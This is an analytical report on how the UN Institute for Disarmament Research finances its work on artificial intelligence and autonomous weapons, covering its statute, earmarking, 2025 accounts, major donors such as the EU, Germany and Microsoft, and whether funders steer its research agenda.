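# How UNIDIR's research on artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons is funded

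## How UNIDIR gets and spends its money

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is a UN research institute that studies weapons, arms control and international security. The UN set it up in Geneva in October 1980, and it is still based there. UNIDIR describes itself as autonomous. The Secretary-General appoints its Director, currently Robin Geiss, who reports every year to the General Assembly, where all member states sit. Research on artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons belongs to the institute's Security and Technology Programme, which also covers cybersecurity and other new technologies. It was the largest programme in 2025, with 20.5 of the institute's 77 full-time positions, according to the Director's report for that year (United Nations, 2026). The UN itself pays for very little of this work. UNIDIR depends on voluntary contributions from states, the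 European Union and some other donors, under rules that date from its first years.

### The statute

UNIDIR started as an interim arrangement inside UNITAR, the UN's training institute. In 1982 the General Assembly made it autonomous and decided that voluntary contributions would fund it. In 1983 the UN's budget advisers objected that the draft statute was vague about when the institute could draw on UN funds, and the Assembly sent the text back for clarification, according to a report on the second draft (United Nations, 1984). States adopted the final version of the statute in December 1984 by 141 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions, as an annex to the UN General Assembly's *United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (1984).

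Under article VII, UNIDIR's main source of finance is voluntary contributions from states and from public and private organisations, which may stop giving. The second source is the subvention, a yearly grant from the UN's main budget, called the regular budget, to which every member state must pay an assessed share. The subvention is optional under the statute and is meant to help pay for the Director and staff. It cannot exceed half of the institute's assured income from voluntary sources, according to the Director's report for 2017 (United Nations, 2018). Assured income is what donors have already paid or promised in writing when the UN considers the grant. The 2025 subvention was well below this limit, since half of that year's voluntary contributions would be about $5.5 million, seven times what the UN gave.

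The Director drafts the programme of work and the budget, and the Board of Trustees adopts them each year. The Board has the same members as the Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters. The Secretary-General appoints them in a personal capacity, so donors do not gain a seat by funding research. The Board adopted the programme and budget estimates for 2027 after reviewing the institute's finances, according to the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026). For the subvention, the Board only recommends an amount. The Secretary-General passes the recommendation to the General Assembly, which decides.

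Article IV of UNIDIR's statute, which is reproduced on its website, forbids the Director and staff to "seek or receive instructions from any Government" or from any other authority outside the UN. UNIDIR must still follow the UN's financial rules. The UN Controller holds its funds and certifies its annual accounts, and the UN Board of Auditors audits them. UNIDIR must also reimburse the UN for administrative support, and donors' money covers much of the cost.

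### Three degrees of earmarking

Donors vary in how much freedom they give UNIDIR to decide how to spend their money. Tightly earmarked money must go to a specific project, such as a single study or conference. Softly earmarked money must stay within a programme, so money given to the Security and Technology Programme in this way could pay for research on AI or cybersecurity. UNIDIR can spend unearmarked money as it chooses, but this made up only 7 per cent of donor revenue in 2025. In a 2024 text on the institute, the United Nations General Assembly encouraged states to leave their contributions unearmarked or earmark them softly, and to commit for several years if possible. UNIDIR makes the same appeal on its *Funding and support* web page.

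Earmarking also affects who can approve a grant. The Director can accept a contribution if it comes without restrictions or pays for an activity that the Board has approved. Any other contribution needs the Board's consent, and the Board must take the Secretary-General's comments into account.

### What the UN's own money paid for

The subvention for 2025 was $786,442. It arrived in full, though only late in the year. The United Nations report for 2025 accounts for nearly all of it in four lines:

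| Use of the 2025 subvention | Amount | Share of the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Director | $400,626 | 50.9% |
| Executive Officer | $317,956 | 40.4% |
| Quarterly briefings for the UN's regional groups | $17,023 | 2.2% |
| Three events in countries outside the OECD | $42,592 | 5.4% |
| Not used | $8,245 | 1.0% |

(One paragraph of the report has the grant as $786,422, evidently a slip. Two of its tables have $786,442, and the arithmetic agrees with them: the report puts the grant after a possible 20 per cent cut at $629,154, which works only with the higher figure.)

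More than 90 per cent of the money therefore went on two posts. The Executive Officer manages finance, budget and administration and oversees communications. Judging by the published topics, the small remainder did not go to AI work either. The quarterly briefings covered the review of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, craft-produced weapons, cyberviolence, and sexual violence in armed conflict. The events outside the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich industrial countries, took place in Benin, Senegal and Sri Lanka. Their subjects ranged from conventional weapons threats to taking part in arms control bodies.

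None of the subvention pays directly for AI research. It supports that research indirectly by keeping the institute running under a Director who oversees every programme, including AI. The United Nations explained in the Director's 2022 report that everything outside the four lines covered by the subvention relies on voluntary contributions. This includes the whole Security and Technology Programme, including its head and researchers.

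### From agreement to spending

A donor's grant begins with a funding agreement, which the Director has the power to negotiate. The agreement sets the activity, its budget and the period in which UNIDIR must carry it out. The money goes into a special account that the UN Controller keeps for the institute. UNIDIR submits yearly cost plans to the UN Office at Geneva, which handles its procurement, personnel and financial services.

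UNIDIR deducts a percentage charge, called programme support costs, from the grant to pay for administration. The rate is 13 per cent for most donors and 7 per cent for the European Union and UN agencies.

In the United Nations report for 2025, the 13 per cent rate applies to "donor income", but it is not entirely clear what that means. Taken literally, a grant of $100,000 loses $13,000 and leaves $87,000 for the project. The charge could instead be a mark-up on the project's direct costs. The $100,000 would then have to cover those costs plus 13 per cent of them, so the project would get $88,496 ($100,000 divided by 1.13) and the charge would be $11,504. UNIDIR has budgeted this way in the past. Its institutional budget for 2019, in the United Nations report of 2018, added exactly 5 per cent for programme support, or $88,700, to costs of $1,774,000. At the 7 per cent rate, the charge on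 $100,000 would be $7,000 on the first method and $6,542 on the second.

The 2025 accounts do not settle whether the charge applies to contributions or to spending. UNIDIR recorded a charge of $1.380 million. Applying the two rates to the year's contributions before refunds, as the literal reading implies, gives $1.377 million. Applying them to what UNIDIR spent from donor money gives about $1.35 million, which is nearly as close (assuming that spending divided among donors roughly as income did). Spending exceeded income that year, which brings the two results closer together. For an ordinary donor, the two readings differ by about $1,500 on every $100,000.

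What the charge buys is better documented. UNIDIR spent $1,355,957 of the proceeds in 2025. Almost three quarters, $987,311, paid for institutional personnel who prepare budget proposals and financial reports, raise money and run communications. The other $368,646 went to the UN Office at Geneva, mainly for financial services. (The tables disagree on the detail here. One has $307,186 of that office's financial services paid from the charge, while another has only $203,144 of financial services from the office altogether.)

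The support charge did not cover all of the Geneva office's bill, which rose from $484,122 in 2024 to $608,785. More than half of the increase was rent, which went from $60,000 to $130,000 a year even though the General Assembly has asked the Secretary-General to house the institute at a reduced rate. A new accounting standard caused some of the rest, because it required UNIDIR to set up multiple grants in its books, which increased the number of transactions.

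Most of what is left of a grant pays people. UNIDIR hires its researchers as individual contractors through UNOPS, the UN's project services office, and keeps UN staff contracts for heads and deputy heads of programme and core institutional posts. The contractor arrangement is cheaper, although UNOPS charged $378,571 for 55 contracts in 2025, or nearly $6,900 each. Across the institute that year, UNIDIR spent $6.2 million on expert contracts and fees, $3.2 million on employees' salaries and benefits, and $1.2 million on travel. It paid out about $0.3 million in grants and other transfers.

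Projects do not follow the calendar year, so UNIDIR usually ends December with money for unfinished work, which it carries forward. If it changes a project and spends less than the agreed budget, it refunds the difference to the donor, as the United Nations set out in the 2018 report. Refunds for 2025 came to $303,023, nearly all to the United States.

### The accounts for 2025

UNIDIR's revenue fell from $14.3 million in 2024 to $12.7 million in 2025, which the Director attributed to states being more cautious. Its spending rose slightly, from $13.5 million to $13.6 million. The institute covered the $902,000 gap with money carried over from earlier years and reported that its planned work was unaffected. To save money elsewhere, it froze new positions, offered shorter contracts for vacant posts and limited travel to essential trips.

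The same United Nations report also yields totals of $12.15 million and $11.07 million for the year, which is confusing until one adds them up. Voluntary contributions after refunds came to $11.07 million. The subvention and $298,166 from other UN bodies bring that to $12.15 million, the total of the contributions table. Investment income of $449,000 and other revenue of $117,000 make up the remaining distance to $12.7 million. The subvention's weight shifts a little with the choice of denominator:

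| 2025 figure | Amount | Subvention in relation to it |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $13.62 million | 5.8% |
| Total revenue | $12.72 million | 6.2% |
| Contributions table, subvention included | $12.15 million | 6.5% |
| Voluntary contributions alone | $11.07 million | 7.1% (a ratio, since this total excludes the subvention) |

The UN regular budget provides 6.2 per cent of UNIDIR's total revenue, or 6.5 per cent if investment and other revenue are excluded. In its report for 2024 (United Nations, 2025), UNIDIR said it relied on voluntary funding for 95 per cent of its budget. In the contributions table for 2025, voluntary contributions make up a smaller share, at 91 per cent, or 93.5 per cent with money from other UN bodies. UNIDIR counts 44 donors, but the table reaches that number only if one includes three UN bodies and the regular budget, which UNIDIR lists among its donors on its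 website.

UNIDIR now counts a contribution in the year for which the donor gives it, so a pledge of $300,000 in equal parts over three years adds $100,000 to each. In its 2017 accounts, UNIDIR would have counted the whole pledge in the year it was signed. Long-term revenue comparisons are therefore rough, but the growth from $3.2 million in 2017 to $12.7 million in 2025 is much too large to be an accounting effect.

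At the end of 2025 UNIDIR held $10.6 million, equal to about nine months of spending. Donor agreements govern how it uses much of this money, so it could not treat the whole balance as savings. A smaller part is meant as a reserve, made up of unearmarked funds and the interest on them, which UNIDIR aims to keep at 15 to 20 per cent of its annual budget. It must also keep a separate 20 per cent reserve in the fund that receives the support charge. Since 2015 it has kept another $1 million aside in case it has to end staff contracts unexpectedly. UNIDIR's conservative projection for 2027 is revenue of $10.2 million and spending of $14.4 million, with the balance falling to $6.4 million by the end of that year.

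## Who pays for the AI and autonomy research

The annex to UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026) lists one total for each donor and does not divide it by programme or subject. It shows that Germany gave $1,966,585 in 2025, but not whether the money was for work on AI, nuclear weapons or small arms.

UNIDIR must know who paid for some of its AI and autonomy research, since donors tied 44 per cent of the year's revenue to specific projects. Another 49 per cent was softly earmarked, and there may be no definite way to tell how much of that money paid for this research. If a government supports the whole Security and Technology Programme, its share of the AI costs depends on how one divides the programme's costs afterwards. In 2024, donors tied 59 per cent of revenue to specific projects and softly earmarked 36 per cent. The shift towards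 soft earmarking gave UNIDIR more freedom but made the money harder to trace to a subject.

### The size of the AI work

The closest thing to an AI budget is the staffing table, where the Security and Technology Programme has 27 per cent of the institute's positions for 2025. If spending was proportional to positions, the programme cost about $3.6 million that year. Dividing the 11.5 institutional positions (the Director, communications, finance and so on) among the programmes raises the estimate to about $4.3 million. Both estimates are rough because pay varies by position and some programmes spend more than others on travel and events.

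AI accounted for only part of this, and cybersecurity clearly accounted for a good deal. In 2025 UNIDIR ran 28 training initiatives on cybersecurity and international law for more than 750 diplomats and policymakers, and launched Geneva Cyber Week, with 19 events. It also expanded its work on quantum computing. It held its first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics, which drew more than 500 people to Geneva and another 6,000 online. Its fellowship for women in AI attracted more than 250 applications, and it maintained an online portal on national AI policies.

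UNIDIR appears to have a fairly small core of AI researchers. Under the heading *Artificial intelligence and autonomy*, its website listed five new reports between January and mid-June 2026. Four people wrote them, and Yasmin Afina was an author of all five. Three of the reports summarise discussions at the 2025 conference. The one most directly about autonomous weapons is a compendium of scenarios by Giacomo Persi Paoli, who heads the programme, with Ioana Puscas and Afina. Each scenario describes a realistic use of such weapons in the air, on land or at sea, followed by questions about whether that use would comply with the laws of war. Governments that cannot easily model these cases themselves can use the compendium to test their policies, or as a common reference when they compare legal interpretations with other states.

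Counting authors understates the size of the team, because conferences and consultations also need staff who are never listed as authors. But the programme had 13 research positions in 2025, and a good part of them probably went to subjects other than AI.

The estimate also leaves out AI research done outside the technology programme. UNIDIR studied risks and opportunities from AI in its work on biological weapons, and AI's effect on regional security in its Middle East project. In September 2025, UNIDIR published a factsheet by Shimona Mohan on AI and the UN's agenda on women, peace and security. A donor that gave only to one of these areas may therefore have paid for some AI research.

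### The largest donors

The funding figures are not split by subject, so the full donor list is the best guide to who could be paying for the AI research. The shares below are percentages of the $11.07 million in voluntary contributions that remained in 2025 after refunds.

| Donor | 2025 | Share | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | $2,026,287 | 18.3% | $3,222,514 |
| Germany | $1,966,585 | 17.8% | $345,000 |
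| Switzerland | $952,639 | 8.6% | $86,110 |
| Norway | $930,462 | 8.4% | $400,000 |
| Italy | $920,408 | 8.3% | $699,301 |
| Canada | $751,949 | 6.8% | $254,368 |
| Spain | $595,556 | 5.4% | none |
| Netherlands | $575,000 | 5.2% | $300,000 |
| Republic of Korea | $453,400 | 4.1% | $424,564 |
| Microsoft | $250,000 | 2.3% | $30,000 |

(The United Kingdom, with $388,085, and Ireland, with $327,004, came between the Republic of Korea and Microsoft.)

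The first five donors gave about 61 per cent of the money. The European Union and Germany together gave 36 per cent, and each gave about two and a half times as much as the UN subvention.

The money also comes mostly from Europe. The EU and its member states gave 63 per cent of the total, and adding Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom brings the share to 84 per cent. Canada and the Republic of Korea were the only other states to give more than $150,000.

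At the other end, 14 of the 30 donor states gave $20,000 or less. Their combined $148,770 was slightly less than the United States gave on its own. Cameroon, the only African state among the 2025 donors, gave $620. On its funding page UNIDIR says that its 2025 donors represented all UN regional groups, but this is hard to square with its own accounts, which show no contribution that year from any Latin American or Caribbean state. The closest is $45,000 from the Organization of American States. (Chile and Mexico are on the website's longer list of donors for 2023 to 2026, so the claim would hold over several years.)

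The EU's share of UNIDIR's funding may well grow in 2026. In the first quarter, it gave a quarter of the $13.1 million in voluntary contributions that UNIDIR projects for the whole year. Multiplying the quarterly figures by four would not give reliable annual totals, since some donors evidently pay a full year's amount at once. Sweden, for instance, gave $182,949 in 2025 and the same amount in the first three months of 2026. UNIDIR also expects more than $4 million in further contributions during 2026, mainly from regular donors such as France, Germany, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland. The low first-quarter figures for Germany and Switzerland therefore do not mean that they are withdrawing.

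One piece of UNIDIR's AI work can be matched with donations from the governments involved. Spain, the Republic of Korea and the Netherlands conducted the 2025 regional consultations for REAIM, the summit series on military AI, and UNIDIR facilitated them. The three governments together gave the institute $1.62 million that year. A link between the donations and this work is most plausible for Spain, which hosted the third summit in A Coruña in February 2026 and which UNIDIR counts among its new or returning donors for 2025.

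Some of the Spanish money plausibly paid for the consultations, but a government can conduct a consultation without paying for UNIDIR's part in it. France, Kenya and Pakistan were partners in the same consultations. France gave UNIDIR $201,266 in 2025 and Pakistan gave $5,000, while Kenya does not appear in that year's accounts.

### The permanent members of the Security Council

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all contributed in 2025, for the fourth year in a row. UNIDIR mentions this several times in the Director's report. The sums are small:

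| Permanent member | 2025 contribution |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $388,085 |
| France | $201,266 |
| United States | $149,589 |
| Russia | $100,000 |
| China | $20,000 |

These contributions total $858,940, or 7.8 per cent of voluntary contributions. The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, gave $169,589 between them, less than Microsoft gave.

The American figure also needs correcting, because UNIDIR refunded $299,830 to the United States in 2025, about twice what it received from the country that year. The United States therefore got back $150,241 more than it gave. Subtracting the refund lowers the five countries' combined share to about 5 per cent. UNIDIR does not give the reason for the refund in its accounts, but under its usual practice this would be money left over from earlier grants. The United States gave another $100,000 in the first quarter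 of 2026.

### Microsoft and the foundations

Microsoft was the only company among the 2025 donors and ranked twelfth overall. It gave $250,000, or 2.3 per cent of all contributions, but its share of the AI money could be considerably higher. If the whole sum went to the Security and Technology Programme, it covered about 7 per cent of the programme's $3.6 million cost (the lower estimate above). A link to AI is plausible because Microsoft is UNIDIR's partner in RAISE, a roundtable on AI and security, but Microsoft also has a large cybersecurity business, so the money could have supported cyber work.

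Foundations gave almost nothing in 2025. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, contributed $10,000. In the first quarter of 2026, however, the Foundation for the Adaptation of International Geneva gave $1.2 million. ("International Geneva" refers to the UN bodies, diplomatic missions and other international organisations based in the city.) The grant was more than any state except Germany gave in all of 2025, and only the EU gave more in the same quarter.

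The foundation appears to have local origins. Bitesize News' *New foundation to help international Geneva* reported that the canton of Geneva and the Wilsdorf Foundation, which owns the watchmaker Rolex, were setting up a foundation with 50 million Swiss francs to help the international sector there. The article does not name the new foundation, but the purpose matches. If it is the same one, local support for UNIDIR has grown far beyond the $13,670 that the canton and the city of Geneva gave it directly in 2025.

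### The Centre of Excellence

The most likely candidate for the $1.2 million is the Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, which UNIDIR launched on 17 June 2026, less than three months after the quarter ended. The Centre brings together the institute's existing and new work on AI and security. UNIDIR (2026) lists four activities under the Centre on its website: the annual AI conference; RAISE; a framework for responsible conduct by companies that make military AI; and the AI policy portal.

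In UNIDIR's launch interview, *A new home for AI governance* (2026), Geiss and Persi Paoli said they wanted the Centre to add research on AI agents, the spread of AI capabilities to new actors, and risks that cross from one field to another, such as from cybersecurity to biosecurity. They also planned more contact with industry because, they said, the companies developing and deploying AI help determine its effects on security. For governments, the Centre is to produce a lexicon of AI security terms and guidance on national AI and defence strategies. Persi Paoli argued that many of the best methods for testing AI and managing its risks come from civilian work, and that people in the security field seldom have direct contact with those who develop those methods.

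In October, Geiss also announced a forum on military AI for governments, companies and researchers, and an initiative on the misuse of AI by armed groups. By then, according to UNIDIR (2026), the Board of Trustees had taken note of the Centre and another new project, the Science and Technology Watchtower, which gives early warning of technical developments that could affect security.

Switzerland and Pakistan had the most visible roles at the launch. UNIDIR (2026) announced that they would co-host a morning briefing for diplomats and others, where Reto Wollenmann of the Swiss foreign ministry and Husham Ahmed of Pakistan's mission in Geneva would speak on the Centre's expected value. The organisers also planned to invite offers of support at the briefing. UNIDIR (2026) also announced speeches at the evening reception by Alexandre Fasel, a Swiss state secretary, and by representatives of the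 Centre's "founding partners", whom the invitation did not name.

A state's place on the programme is weak evidence that it is paying. Switzerland was UNIDIR's third largest donor in 2025 and has an interest in keeping international work in Geneva, so it would be a plausible funder. Pakistan gave $5,000 in 2025 and nothing in the first quarter of 2026. Its support appears to be diplomatic, and it had already been a partner in the REAIM consultations.

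*FAIG Project Funding for International Geneva Adaptation*, an entry in Kindora's commercial grants directory, lists the Geneva foundation's known conditions: applicants must carry out their projects from Geneva, the projects cannot be part of an organisation's regular activities, and they should affect International Geneva as a whole or an entire sector. The Centre, as a new AI centre in Geneva, would meet the first two and could make a decent case for the third.

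But the Watchtower was also new, so it is another possibility. The grant could also have been meant to help UNIDIR adapt its operations and stay in Geneva. UNIDIR said in the Director's report that it was reassessing where to locate its staff because of rising costs, and Geneva's finance minister, Nathalie Fontanet, said that the new foundation was meant to help the sector "reorganize itself". A grant for this purpose would fit that aim, although the rule against funding regular activities would probably exclude ordinary salaries and rent.

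UNIDIR's accounts do not give a purpose for the $1.2 million, so they do not show that it was for the Centre. The sum equals about a third of the lower estimate for the entire Security and Technology Programme in 2025. If all of it went to the Centre, a Geneva foundation that gave UNIDIR nothing in 2025 would be among the main funders of its AI research.

*New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story by Edith Lederer published by ABC News, describes the new Centre and then adds that, according to a statement by Geiss in October, "it received funding from all five major nuclear powers". Read on its own, the sentence means that China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had all paid for the Centre.

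Geiss was more likely talking about UNIDIR as a whole, since the institute regularly says the same of its general funding. The accounts give this reading some support. Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had contributed by the end of March 2026, but France and China had not. For all five to have funded the Centre specifically, France and China would have had to pay later in the year, or UNIDIR would have had to use money they gave earlier. Either is possible, but China's last recorded contribution was the $20,000 from 2025, which would have covered only a small part of a research centre's costs.

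## Whether donors steer the AI research

Critics of UN funding have argued for years that donors shape what UN bodies do. None appears to have made this argument about UNIDIR's AI research, so applying it there means extrapolating from other parts of the UN and from private think tanks. Most of the case that donors do not steer the research comes from UNIDIR itself.

### The case that donors steer

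A project that no donor wants to pay for does not happen. Donors who fund one project at a time can therefore shape a research agenda over the years without ever telling a researcher what to conclude. Baumann and Haug (2024), in *Financing the United Nations*, argue that earmarking has given a few mostly Western donors a disproportionate say across the UN system. In their view donors need not even apply pressure, because UN officials anticipate what the main contributors want in order to keep the money coming. That is plausible, but Baumann and Haug take it from an earlier study and do not test it. (Their publisher, the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, is one of UNIDIR's smaller donors.)

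Erin Graham, who studies international organisations at the University of Notre Dame, argues in a 2023 book that small changes to funding rules in the 1940s and 1960s sidelined decisions by the whole UN membership, according to the Kellogg Institute's *Erin Graham* page. One such change came in 1967, when the UN Development Programme dropped its ban on earmarking. In *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations*, Graham describes a contradiction between the equality the UN professes and the way it allocates money. Each state has one vote in the General Assembly, but it can pay for its own project without a vote. Her evidence is about rules and institutions, so it is of little help in judging whether money changes what a researcher writes.

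The closest evidence on whether donors steer UNIDIR's AI research comes from nuclear policy. In *No such thing as a free donation* (2022), Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas of Sciences Po in Paris surveyed the funding of 45 leading think tanks and conducted interviews. They found that almost all of the think tanks took money from nuclear weapons contractors or from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, and that this funding had real effects on intellectual freedom. The second finding must rest mainly on the interviews, since too few of the think tanks lacked such funding to allow a comparison.

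The parallel with AI is reasonably close, because UNIDIR's donors include governments with an interest in military AI and a company that sells to armed forces. But unlike private think tanks, UNIDIR has a UN statute that forbids it to take instructions from governments. In *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, Egeland and Pelopidas call for more openness about funding as a first remedy. UNIDIR provides some of this openness by publishing donor totals and naming funders in its reports.

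### The case that UNIDIR decides

In the Director's report for 2025, UNIDIR describes its advice as impartial and points to the range of its donors, which include rival powers. The implied argument is that China, Russia and the United States would probably not all keep funding an institute that one of them controlled. Donors do not choose the Board that approves the programme of work, and a grant to a whole programme lets UNIDIR choose the questions. For example, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2025), UNIDIR's road map on military AI, acknowledges support from seven governments and Microsoft for the programme that produced it, so the programme did not depend on a single sponsor.

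Political scientists have reasons to expect some independence from funders. Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023), in *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, point out that funders who disagree struggle to control an agency jointly. Funders also depend on staff who know the subject better than they do. This dependence probably exists at UNIDIR too, since a foreign ministry that wants a study of military AI may well need UNIDIR's researchers to identify the questions worth asking.

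However, disagreement among donors protects an institute only if they pool their money. A government that pays for its own project does not need the others to agree, and Heinzel and colleagues cite growing disagreement as one reason donors turned to earmarking.

The rival powers are also largely missing from the listed funders of the AI work. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2024) lists the funders of the Security and Technology Programme as Microsoft, seven European governments and the Republic of Korea. In that list and two later ones, the United Kingdom and France are the only permanent members of the Security Council. China, Russia and the United States may still support the programme through unearmarked money, but their contributions to UNIDIR are small.

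Board approval is also a fairly loose check. In June 2025 the Board endorsed the general direction of UNIDIR's work for 2026 and the continuation of five programmes and two projects. UNIDIR planned to write each programme's research agenda later, in the first half of 2026. The Board could stop UNIDIR from moving into an unsuitable field, but on this evidence it does not choose the research questions.

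### What the earmarking figures can show

| Type of money | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tightly earmarked | 59% | 44% |
| Softly earmarked | 36% | 49% |
| Unearmarked | 5% ($677,153) | 7% ($909,856) |

UNIDIR calls the change a slight improvement, but donors still earmarked 93 per cent of the money in 2025 for a particular programme or something more specific.

The percentages do not show who had the idea for a project. A ministry may have commissioned it, or UNIDIR's researchers may have written a proposal and then looked for funding. The percentages also cover the whole institute, and the funding mix for AI research could be quite different.

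The improvement looks smaller in dollars. If UNIDIR calculated the shares from total revenue, which roughly fits the unearmarked sums, tightly earmarked money fell from about $8.4 million to $5.6 million, while softly earmarked money rose only from about $5.1 million to $6.2 million. Less restricted funding replaced at most about half of the lost project money, and the rest was a fall in income.

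None of this is evidence about whether donors influence UNIDIR's findings. A donor could tightly earmark money for a study and still give UNIDIR complete freedom over its conclusions, or could give unearmarked money and quietly stop after reading a report it disliked.

### The REAIM consultations

The 2025 consultations for REAIM are a useful test of whether donors steer the research because governments with a stake in the results paid for the work. Spain, the Republic of Korea and the Netherlands convened five meetings between May and December, in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. France, Pakistan and Kenya each co-hosted one. The meetings were meant to inform the 2026 summit in Spain.

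*The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) states that the Republic of Korea and Spain funded the resulting study, and lists the Netherlands only as a funder of the wider programme. UNIDIR had already written a similar report on the 2024 consultations, *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2024), which credited the programme's funders. Spain and the Republic of Korea therefore did not introduce the topic with their project money in 2025. But the Republic of Korea and the Netherlands, which launched REAIM and convened the 2024 consultations, were already among the programme's funders by then.

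It is less clear who set the questions for the consultations. Afina describes UNIDIR as their "knowledge partner" but does not say who wrote the agenda. In its account of the summit, UNIDIR (2026) took credit for the "design and delivery" of the consultations and said it had advised the host states since well before the first summit in 2023. UNIDIR's staff therefore probably drafted much of the agenda for governments they were already advising.

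Participants discussed their national policies, then why their governments had or had not endorsed the documents from earlier summits, and finally what they wanted in the next summit's programme and outcome document. The last discussion was the most useful to the hosts. UNIDIR also ran an exercise on buying and using military AI, which participants in the 2024 consultations had recommended.

Afina reports a good deal of criticism. Some participants saw REAIM as a Western-led initiative and worried about double standards. Others wanted to know how the hosts decided whom to invite. A significant number of states doubted that a forum outside the UN could be the right long-term place for talks between governments. Several states, notably in Latin America and the Caribbean, objected to treating greater lethality as an "opportunity" of responsible AI.

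Some of the complaints concerned a funder, the Republic of Korea, which had hosted the 2024 summit and produced its outcome document, the Blueprint for Action. Afina records that some Latin American and Caribbean states feared the document's reference to nuclear weapons could legitimise such weapons. A few states also said they had first seen the text at the summit itself. A funder with tight control over the report would probably have removed these complaints.

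Still, publishing these complaints may not have harmed the funders much. A government that wants more states to endorse the next document benefits from learning why they refused the last one. Afina also attributes the criticism to unnamed participants, while she herself writes of REAIM's "growing success" and the "tremendous value" of the regional meetings. She treats new national strategies in Africa as a sign of the meetings' impact, but her evidence is that the strategies appeared after the 2024 meetings and that participants saw a connection. UNIDIR had facilitated the 2025 meetings and advised the hosts, so it was partly judging its own work.

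Afina recommends a long-term strategy for REAIM that leaves room for UN discussions, as many participants wanted. Publishing a conclusion that REAIM should end and leave the subject to the UN would have been a harder test of UNIDIR's independence from its donors. According to UNIDIR, Geiss called at the summit for coherence between REAIM and the growing UN processes.

Graham's argument fits this case better than the claim that donors suppress findings. Many states told UNIDIR that they preferred to hold such talks inside the UN, but two governments could still pay a UN institute to study and support a forum outside the UN without asking the other members to vote. But the Republic of Korea, as well as funding REAIM, paid for a 2025 series of discussions on military AI run by the UN's disarmament office, according to UNODA's *Key Takeaways of The Military AI, Peace & Security Dialogues 2025*.

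### Microsoft, RAISE and the industry framework

Microsoft provides only a small share of UNIDIR's income, but its staff are involved in the AI work. UNIDIR and Microsoft launched the RAISE roundtable in Bellagio, Italy, in March 2024. UNIDIR describes the roundtable as neutral, trusted and independent on its web page, *RAISE*. Of the 26 listed members, two work for Microsoft and two for UNIDIR. The others include a Dutch foreign ministry official and researchers from Tsinghua University and Russia's Diplomatic Academy. Some members have chosen to stay off the public list.

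RAISE's membership is so mixed that Microsoft could not easily dictate its conclusions, but the company may have more influence over which subjects come up. Participants at the first meeting agreed on six themes, and UNIDIR and Microsoft hosted a session on them at the 2024 REAIM summit. UNIDIR then designed the programme of its 2025 AI conference to build on RAISE's work (UNIDIR, 2026). Four of the themes (knowledge-building, trust-building, the human element and destabilisation) are also headings in Afina's report on the 2025 consultations. This is weak evidence of steering, because the themes are so broad that almost anyone in the field might have picked them. But it does show that the agenda of a forum a donor helped to start can spread into UNIDIR's other work.

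The conflict of interest is sharper in UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026). The project's web page is dated 29 January 2026, and UNIDIR launched the project with the UN human rights office at the summit a few days later. The project aims to produce voluntary guidelines for companies that make military AI. Governments could also use the guidelines when deciding what to demand from suppliers.

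The page for UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* names Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation as contributors. Microsoft is therefore helping to write standards for its own industry while funding the institute in charge of them. Baumann and Haug quote an earlier work's warning that the UN's standard-setting should not depend financially on interested parties, and Microsoft is one. A company might reasonably prefer voluntary guidelines to binding rules, or vague guidelines to precise ones.

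UNIDIR argues that companies make many of the important decisions, from system design and testing to maintenance after a sale, so guidelines written without them could be impractical, or companies could ignore them. States seem to agree that contact with industry is needed. Participants in all five REAIM consultations called it critical, though they also had reservations, and Afina reports a wish for a channel to industry that is "neutral and independent".

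UNIDIR describes real but incomplete safeguards. Governments, civil society and academics can take part alongside companies. The guidelines are to be based on international law and draw on the UN's principles on business and human rights. Contributing implies no endorsement and creates no binding commitment, but this protects contributors more than it protects the guidelines from their influence.

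Some contributors have asked UNIDIR not to name them. The web page does not explain who decides when contributors disagree, or whether "contributing" can include money. Before the launch, UNIDIR and the human rights office held a closed meeting with industry under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not identify who said it. An outsider would therefore struggle to trace a sentence in the finished guidelines to a company.

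Microsoft also had some part in the REAIM report. Afina thanks Michael Karimian, among others, for support, reviews and suggestions, but doesn't give his employer. The RAISE list identifies him as a director at Microsoft. One of the report's main conclusions is that responsible AI cannot be put into practice without structured engagement with industry. Participants had said much the same, so his involvement does not mean that he influenced this conclusion, but the report should have stated where he worked.

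There appears to be no published criticism of Microsoft's role in RAISE or the framework, and so no reply from UNIDIR. The lack of criticism is only mildly reassuring, because few people follow the work closely and some of it takes place in private.

### What UNIDIR can afford to study

A lack of money limits the research even when no donor is trying to influence it. UNIDIR prepared two budgets for 2026, a conservative one of $12.6 million and an "aspirational" one of $16.9 million. The $4.3 million difference is for work the institute would like to do but cannot count on donors to fund. In July it expected to spend $14.0 million over the year. For 2027 it projects a deficit of $4.2 million on cautious assumptions, and it has warned that it may have to cut costs further.

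When a question interests researchers but no donor, the researchers have to compete for unearmarked money to study it. UNIDIR received $909,856 of this money in 2025, which would have covered about a quarter of the Security and Technology Programme's estimated cost. That money also has to support every other programme. UNIDIR plans to make any money above its reserve available for research and core functions in 2026 and 2027.

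Earmarking itself uses up some of what remains. Heinzel and colleagues studied 7,571 projects that the World Bank and four other development organisations approved between 1990 and 2020, and found that earmarked projects performed worse than comparable projects paid for from general funds. At the World Bank, for which they had cost data, earmarked projects also cost more to supervise. They attribute this to the time that staff spend raising money, looking after donors and reporting to them.

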